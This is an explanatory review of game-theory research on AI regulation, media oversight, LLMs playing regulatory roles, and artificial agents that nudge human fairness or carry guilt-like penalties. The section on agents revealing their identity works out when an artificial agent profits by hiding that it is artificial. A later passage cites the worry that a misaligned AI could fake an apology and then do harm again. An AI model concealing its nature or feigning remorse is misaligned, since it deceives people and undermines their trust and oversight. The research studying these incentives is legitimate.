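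The race papers assume that a government can simply apply regulation. Alalawi and colleagues modelled regulators as players too, with their own costs and temptations. Cimpeanu is third of the eleven authors, who are listed alphabetically. The paper came out as a preprint in March 2024, and the journal version is dated 2026.

The model has separate populations of users, developers and regulators, and each game involves one member of each. Users either trust and adopt an AI system or don't. Developers build either safe AI, at an extra cost of 0.5, or unsafe AI. Regulators either pay to enforce the rules or cut corners. An enforcing regulator imposes a penalty of 1.5, at a cost of 0.5 to itself, on a developer of unsafe AI if the user adopts the product. When a user adopts, the developer and the regulator each receive 4, which for the regulator could represent tax funding, for example. Safe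 AI is worth 4 to the user, while unsafe AI is worth either 0.8 or −0.4, depending on how risky the technology is.

The authors compared three versions. In the basic one, regulators get no reward for enforcement. In another, the government rewards them for catching unsafe developers. In the last, users also look at the regulator's reputation and adopt only if it enforces the rules, which the paper calls conditional trust. The table gives what a regulator gains by enforcing instead of cutting corners, if all users are willing to trust and the reward, where there is one, is 2:

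| Version | Cost of enforcing | Gain if all developers are unsafe | Gain if all developers are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Reward for catching unsafe developers | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Reward and conditional trust | 0.5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Reward and conditional trust | 5 | 0.5 | −1 |

In the basic version, regulators are always worse off if they enforce the rules, so they stop, and developers then have no reason to be safe. A larger penalty for developers would not help, because no regulator would impose it. Rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers works only while there are some to catch. Once developers become safe, regulators no longer gain from enforcing and unsafe development returns, so the populations can cycle. In the finite-population simulations, users never adopt AI if unsafe AI harms them, and the reward then has no effect.

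Conditional trust solves this when enforcement costs little, because a regulator that fails to enforce the rules loses the payoff of 4 it gets from adoption. Safe AI, enforcement and trust can then last if this payoff exceeds the cost of enforcement and the penalty for unsafe AI exceeds the cost of safety. When enforcement costs 5, it exceeds the regulator's payoff from adoption. Cautious users can then be worse off than trusting ones, because they miss out on AI that would have benefited them even if it was unsafe.

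### Journalists as watchdogs

Conditional trust requires users to know which regulators do their job, and Alalawi and colleagues assume that users have this information. Balabanova and colleagues added a fourth population to provide it, made up of journalists and other commentators. Cimpeanu is fifth of 18 authors, again listed alphabetically. A commentator can pay to investigate and always give correct advice, or save the money and be wrong with some probability. Correct advice improves the commentator's reputation, and wrong advice damages it.

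If all users follow the advice, investigating is worthwhile when its cost is less than the chance of being wrong without it multiplied by the combined value of the reputation gained and the damage avoided. With a 50% chance of error, that combined value must exceed 1 for an investigation costing 0.5, and 10 for one costing 5.

The effect on regulators depends on whom the commentators investigate. If they report accurately on developers, unsafe products lose customers and developers become safe without enforcement, so regulators stop enforcing. Reporting on regulators instead makes formal enforcement more worthwhile. The authors take this as an argument for making regulators and companies, as well as AI systems, more transparent.

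Correia da Fonseca and colleagues, with Cimpeanu fourth of 18 authors, removed the regulator from the model. Users can always adopt, never adopt, pay for good media that judge developers correctly with probability q, or follow free media that are right half the time. Suppose q is 0.9, all users follow good media and each adoption is worth 0.4 to the developer. A safe developer then earns 0.36 on average before costs and an unsafe one 0.04, so being safe can be more profitable only if it costs less than 0.32. In the paper's calculations with a mixture of users, cooperation collapsed at a lower safety cost of about 0.25, and also when good media cost users more than about 0.35.

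When good media lead most developers to be safe, users can save money by adopting everything without paying for information. Unsafe developers then return until information is worth paying for again. In the replicator equation, 38.6% of the 1,172,286 starting mixtures of strategies tested ended with no adoption and no safe AI. Simulated agents escaped this trap by experimenting.

The paper counts only harm to the product's user. Buyers have much less reason to pay for warnings about harm to other people, such as biased decisions or political polarisation, so the media may regulate those harms less effectively.

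### Language models in the roles

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues assigned large language models (LLMs) the roles of user, developer and regulator. Cimpeanu is sixth of 18 authors. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o and Mistral Large. Both date from 2024, and much more capable models have since replaced them. The researchers described the game and its payoffs in a prompt, used the same LLM for all three roles, and ran games of one and ten rounds. They took the payoffs from Alalawi and colleagues' game-theoretic model, so they could compare the results with its predictions.

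The two language models gave different results on the paper's central question. In one-round games with conditional trust and cheap regulation, theory predicts that users will trust AI, developers will build it safely and regulators will enforce the rules. GPT-4o mostly behaved this way, but with Mistral Large, users refused AI, developers cut corners and regulators failed to enforce the rules. When regulation is expensive, theory predicts that cooperation will mostly fail. Mistral Large's choices matched this prediction, while GPT-4o remained fairly cooperative.

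Without conditional trust, theory usually predicted that users would adopt AI even though developers and regulators cut corners. Users played by GPT-4o mostly refused to adopt it, while regulators played by GPT-4o enforced more often as the reward for catching unsafe developers grew. When regulation was expensive, Mistral Large agents tended toward full cooperation.

Repeating a game usually helps cooperation, because players can respond to each other's earlier choices. With GPT-4o, however, developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so over the ten rounds, while users' trust stayed low. With Mistral Large, cooperation dipped and then recovered. The researchers also ran games with conditional trust in which they told one player at a time to behave in a certain way, such as cautiously or aggressively. In most of these games, both language models settled on no trust,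 unsafe development and no enforcement.

Buscemi and colleagues suggest that the models may have absorbed public distrust of AI companies and regulators from their training data, but they did not test this. The models may also have handled the payoffs badly. The comparison with theory is loose because the theory predicts what a population settles into after a long period of copying, while a language model in a one-round game chooses once. Since changing the model can reverse the result, these experiments are weak evidence of how people would behave.

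Balabanova and colleagues ran a similar test with commentators, using the same two models. When the reputational benefit was high enough, the commentators investigated, as predicted. But most regulators still failed to enforce the rules when commentators investigated them, contrary to the theory.

Cimpeanu is 21st in the author list of the broader report by Hammond and colleagues on interactions between AI systems. The report covers miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and its risk categories include network effects and selection pressures.

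The regulation models all treat trusting an AI system and adopting it as the same thing. The more recent *Disentangling trust from cooperation* separates them. It treats trust as a mental shortcut that saves effort, because people check less often on partners they trust. This appears to be the 2025 paper led by Perret on which the bibliography site rankdblp lists Cimpeanu as fourth of five authors.

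In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), working without Cimpeanu, applied this idea to AI users and developers. They found that safe AI became widely used only if the penalty for unsafe work was larger than the cost of safety and the cost of checking was low enough for users to check occasionally. If users trusted developers completely, developers could pass more and more risk on to them.

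## Fairness and guilt among people and artificial agents

In the regulation models, people decide whether to use AI but never play against it. Cimpeanu has also modelled hybrid populations, in which humans learn by copying each other while artificial agents follow fixed rules. He used these models to study whether a small number of artificial agents could change how people treat one another.

### Nudging people towards fair offers

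Cimpeanu and Stewart studied this in the ultimatum game, where learners left to themselves end up offering nothing and accepting anything. The artificial agents push against both habits. When they respond, they are more likely to accept a higher offer, with probability

f(p) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ × (p − m)))

Here p is the offer, m (set at 0.25) is the offer the artificial agents accept half the time, and θ sets how sharply acceptance rises around m. When the agents propose, they offer each person the lowest amount they guess that person would accept, so people who demand more get more. The main simulations had 100 humans, who unknowingly had one in ten of their interactions with an artificial agent.

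The agents have to be quite strict for this to work. If everyone offers and demands the same share, someone who raises their offer by 0.01 loses 0.01 in the nine games out of ten played with people, who would have accepted the old offer anyway. Extra acceptances from the artificial agents must make up for that loss. By the paper's formula, this requires a θ of about 50, at which the agents accept 8% of offers of 0.2 and 92% of offers of 0.3.

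Even then, the population can settle in three different ways. These are the values the formulas give for θ = 100:

| Outcome | Offer | Lowest offer accepted | Games between two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.27 | 0.27 | the responder accepts and gets 0.27 |
| Selfishness | 0 | 0 | the proposer keeps everything |
| Fairness only towards machines | 0.29 | 0.5 | the responder refuses and both get nothing |

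The last outcome arises when people demand more than other people offer. Because they already refuse each other's offers, they lose nothing with people by demanding even more, and they gain more from the artificial agents. Demands then rise to the maximum the model allows, and offers settle at the level that earns the most from the agents. Cimpeanu and Stewart call this "unintended consequences". It is arguably worse than selfishness, because nine games in ten produce nothing for anyone.

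The simulations started from a grid of 101 by 101 combinations of offer and demand, with 20 runs of each. All three outcomes were common, and the starting point affected which one occurred in a complicated way. When the agents instead set m at 0.5, the machines-only outcome disappeared, leaving either equal splits or selfishness. This makes sense because an offer high enough to satisfy such an agent would also satisfy any person in the model.

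But when people start out offering nothing, strict agents give them little reward for offering slightly more, because they refuse an offer of 0.05 almost as surely as an offer of 0. With m back at 0.25 and a less strict θ of 10, the agents are certain to break up the selfish outcome only if they account for more than about 62% of people's interactions. At θ = 50, they would have to account for nearly all of them.

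### When an artificial agent gains by hiding

Cimpeanu and Stewart then let the agents reveal that they are artificial. People may respond by changing their offers and demands by a fixed percentage, while the agent may get better at guessing what they will accept. The agent's payoff changes linearly with how often it reveals itself, so it does best by revealing itself either always or never.

In one of the paper's settings, people offer 0.4 and demand 0.4, θ is 10, and an agent that reveals itself avoids a tenth of the guesses that would have been too low. Suppose people offer a known agent 5% less but demand the same as before. The agent loses about 0.028 from the lower offers and gains 0.06 multiplied by the share of its guesses that used to be too low. It therefore benefits from revealing itself only if less than about 53% of its guesses were already high enough, so a more capable agent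 has more reason to hide. Other reactions can reverse this pattern, and if people offer known agents more without raising their demands, an agent always benefits from revealing itself.

The calculation covers only the agent's own earnings, so the conclusion that agents can often do best without deception does not mean that avoiding deception is best for the people involved.

A recent experiment suggests that people treat opponents worse when told they are AI. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people bargain in groups of three, where any two could agree how to split 12 points. Each player saw the others labelled "Human" or "AI", although all were human. In mixed groups, players labelled AI earned about 18% less per round. When players labelled Human faced one opponent of each kind, their opening offers averaged 3.33 points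 to the "human" and 2.39 to the "AI", or 28% less.

The gap showed little sign of narrowing over ten rounds. It was about the same when the instructions described the AI as acting for a person, so people who send an AI to bargain for them could lose out too. If people cut their ultimatum offers to known agents by the same 28%, honesty in the example above would be worthwhile only if it improved the agent's guesses by about 26 percentage points, and in that setting it can improve them by at most 10. This comparison is rough because the two games differ, but it suggests that hiding would be the better choice.

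Cimpeanu and Stewart also found that deception helped in a repeated donation game. They counted how many strategies would guarantee a person a large enough share of the joint payoff to keep playing, while leaving the agent at least half. If the benefit of cooperating is 1.5 times its cost and the person insists on 40%, only about one strategy in 10,000 works. Usually even fewer work once the person knows the agent is artificial. However, this is the chance of picking a working strategy at random. Cimpeanu and Stewart derived which strategies work, so a designer could choose one.

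### Guilt as a self-imposed cost

In a 2025 paper, Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han examine whether agents could keep each other cooperative by penalising themselves. An agent that feels guilt after defecting deducts an amount from its own payoff. Guilt can be non-social, which the agent feels whatever its partner is like, or social, which it does not feel towards a defector who feels no guilt. Social guilt may reduce its payoff further, because the agent has to find out what its partner feels.

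Cimpeanu and colleagues compare six strategies in a prisoner's dilemma of ten rounds. The table gives an agent's total payoff in the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, when guilt costs 2 and finding out about the partner is free:

| Strategy | Behaviour | Against a guiltless defector | Against its own kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | always cooperates | −10 | 10 |
| Guiltless defector | always defects | 0 | 0 |
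| Non-social, keeps defecting | pays for guilt every round | −20 | −20 |
| Non-social, reforms | defects once, pays once, then cooperates | −11 | 7 |
| Social, keeps defecting | pays every round, except against guiltless defectors | 0 | −20 |
| Social, reforms | defects once, pays once, then cooperates, except against guiltless defectors | 0 | 7 |

Social and non-social reformers both do well with their own kind, but a guiltless defector takes 18 from a non-social reformer and nothing from a social one. Non-social guilt therefore never became established in a well-mixed population.

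Social guilt must lower payoffs enough to deter agents that feel guilty but keep defecting. If guilt has no cost, such an agent earns 18 against a social reformer, while two reformers playing each other earn 9 each. If guilt costs 2, the agent loses that amount ten times and ends up with −2. Reformers have the advantage over these agents only when the guilt cost and the social cost together exceed c, the cost of cooperating.

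But above that level, reformers lose out to plain cooperators, who avoid the penalty, and defectors then exploit the cooperators. Reformers can replace the defectors, so the population tends to cycle. Social guilt was therefore most common in well-mixed populations when guilt cost about as much as cooperating, and only if the social cost was small.

On a lattice of 900 agents, with b at 2 and a social cost of 0 or 0.1, social reformers dominated over a much wider range of guilt costs, from about 1 to 8. In direct competition, reformers have the advantage over guiltless defectors when the guilt cost plus 11 times the social cost is below 9. So they dominated almost everywhere they could beat both kinds of defector. Plain cooperators form clusters on the lattice, which makes it harder for defectors to return through them.

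Clusters can also protect non-social guilt if cooperation is valuable enough. Suppose a non-social reformer has three neighbours like itself and one that is a guiltless defector. The defector's other neighbours are all defectors. With b = 2 and a guilt cost of 2, the reformer scores 10 and the defector 18. Raising b to 4 changes their scores to 64 and 36. Consistent with this, non-social guilt became common in the simulations on scale-free networks of 1,000 agents when b was 4, and cooperation was higher than on the lattice.

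A plain cooperator in the same position would score 80 against the defector's 40, so guilt may not be needed at that benefit. On the lattice with b = 4, plain cooperators did take over across much of the range. As in the race model, the scale-free result may also depend on agents adding up their scores over all their neighbours.

The model has no accidental defections, and every guilty agent starts by defecting on purpose. Guilt might be more useful if agents could defect by accident, since it could help partners recover from a mistake.

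### Can a chatbot apologise?

Science News covered the paper in *Can AI ‘feel’ guilt?*, where Cimpeanu suggested that people may find it easier to trust an agent if they feel it "thinks in the same way that you think". He also said that emotions, at least in function, might emerge in groups of AIs that can mutate or program themselves. The 2025 simulations did not test either idea, because they included no humans and started with guilty strategies already in the population.

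Science News also interviewed Sarita Rosenstock, a philosopher at the University of Melbourne who has modelled guilt herself. She warned against drawing strong conclusions from one study, because simulations depend on so many assumptions, but credited the paper with showing where guilt can and cannot last. She also objected that a present-day chatbot loses basically nothing by apologizing, so a misaligned AI could pretend to be sorry and then do harm again.

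The model supports her second objection. When guilt carries no penalty, agents that feel it and keep defecting do better than those that reform. Faked guilt would be an even bigger problem, but guiltless defectors in the model cannot pretend to feel guilty. For guilt to work between real AI systems, the penalty would have to be one that others could check, such as losing a deposit.

It is also unclear whether "guilt" is the right word for software. In *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, Rosenstock and Cailin O'Connor argue that if evolution favours a behaviour that guilt causes in humans, it should also favour guilt. That reasoning depends on the human link between guilt and the behaviour, but a program could take a penalty and start cooperating without any emotion.

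### Strict receivers and generous proposers

In February 2026, Cimpeanu returned to the ultimatum game with Zhao Song, Chen Shen and Han. Their model puts proposers and receivers (the responders of the earlier models) in separate groups, like employers and job applicants. Human proposers offer either 0.5 or 0.1, and human receivers either insist on 0.5 or accept anything. They study which group to add artificial agents to, whereas in the fairness papers an institution had to choose which human role to pay.

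Strict AI receivers, which refuse low offers, worked much better than AI proposers that always offer 0.5. Suppose there are 100 human receivers, all lenient. A proposer who offers 0.1 earns 0.9 each time. With 100 strict AI receivers added, half of those offers fail and the proposer's average falls to 0.45, less than the 0.5 from a fair offer.

On these payoffs alone, fair offers would earn more than unfair ones only with more than 80 AI receivers. In the full dynamics, where human receivers also learn, about 58 were enough to maintain fairness under the strongest selection tested.

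Generous AI proposers offer 0.5 to everyone, so receivers gain nothing from being strict. These proposers had no effect under strong selection. A proposer designed to fix this predicts what each receiver will accept and offers 0.5 only to the strict ones. About eight of these were enough under the strongest selection.

If human proposers are generous, strict receivers average 0.5 and lenient ones 0.47, because the eight AI proposers give lenient receivers only 0.1. But if all human proposers are stingy, strict receivers average 0.04 and lenient ones 0.1. Eight agents therefore help to keep a fair population fair, but lenient receivers still do better in an unfair one. The paper's results are long-run averages, which do not show how long the change might take.

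The authors also varied the offers, the intensity of selection and the number of AI agents. With the simpler agents, the population was almost always fully fair in about 88% of the combinations, compared with about 50% for the predicting proposer. But many of those combinations included large numbers of both AI proposers and AI receivers, so the difference doesn't show that the simpler agents are better. The predicting proposer depended more on the payoffs and worked best when the low offer was very low and the high offer very high.

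Another weakness of relying on strict receivers is that the model assumes proposers make the same offer to everyone. If proposers could recognise the AI receivers, they could offer 0.5 to the 58 machines and 0.1 to 100 lenient people. They would then keep 0.75 on average, compared with 0.5 if they were fair to everyone. In the experiment by Godazgar and colleagues, people did change their offers when they saw an AI label, although they offered the AI less. So strict AI receivers might help people only if proposers can't tell which receivers are artificial.

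### How well can AI read a partner?

All three models assume that agents can learn what their partners want or feel. The predicting proposer knows every receiver's strategy, and agents with social guilt always recognise a guiltless defector. The 2023 model allows for wrong guesses, but treats the effect of overestimating a demand as negligible. In practice, overestimates would give people more than they demand and so weaken their reason to demand more.

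Tests of language models have had mixed results. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 160 negotiations over five issues between pairs of AI agents with hidden preferences. The agents identified their partner's top priority 51.2% of the time, against 20% for random guessing, but misjudged the lowest value the partner would accept by an average of 22.9 points out of 100. In the 2026 fairness model, the two kinds of receiver have thresholds well apart, and the midpoint between the two offers is 0.3. An error of 0.23 could still lead an agent to estimate the threshold of a receiver who insists on 0.5 as 0.27, which is below that midpoint.

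Some errors came from the agents' own interests. When Li and colleagues changed a model's own payoffs but kept the transcript the same, its accuracy in identifying the negotiator's top priority changed by 15 percentage points. An artificial agent might therefore misread people in a consistent direction, so its mistakes would not partly cancel out as random ones would.

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), language models that had information about their partner's preferences formed accurate beliefs about those preferences but often failed to use them in bargaining. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) reports that training a small model to infer its counterpart's preferences improved both its inferences and its negotiating.

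Li and colleagues tested AI agents against each other, so their error rates may not apply to people. An agent also has an easier task in an ultimatum game than in a negotiation over five issues, especially if it can see which offers a person has accepted before. A proposer that can predict which offers a person will accept is therefore more plausible on a platform that keeps such records than in a one-off meeting between strangers.
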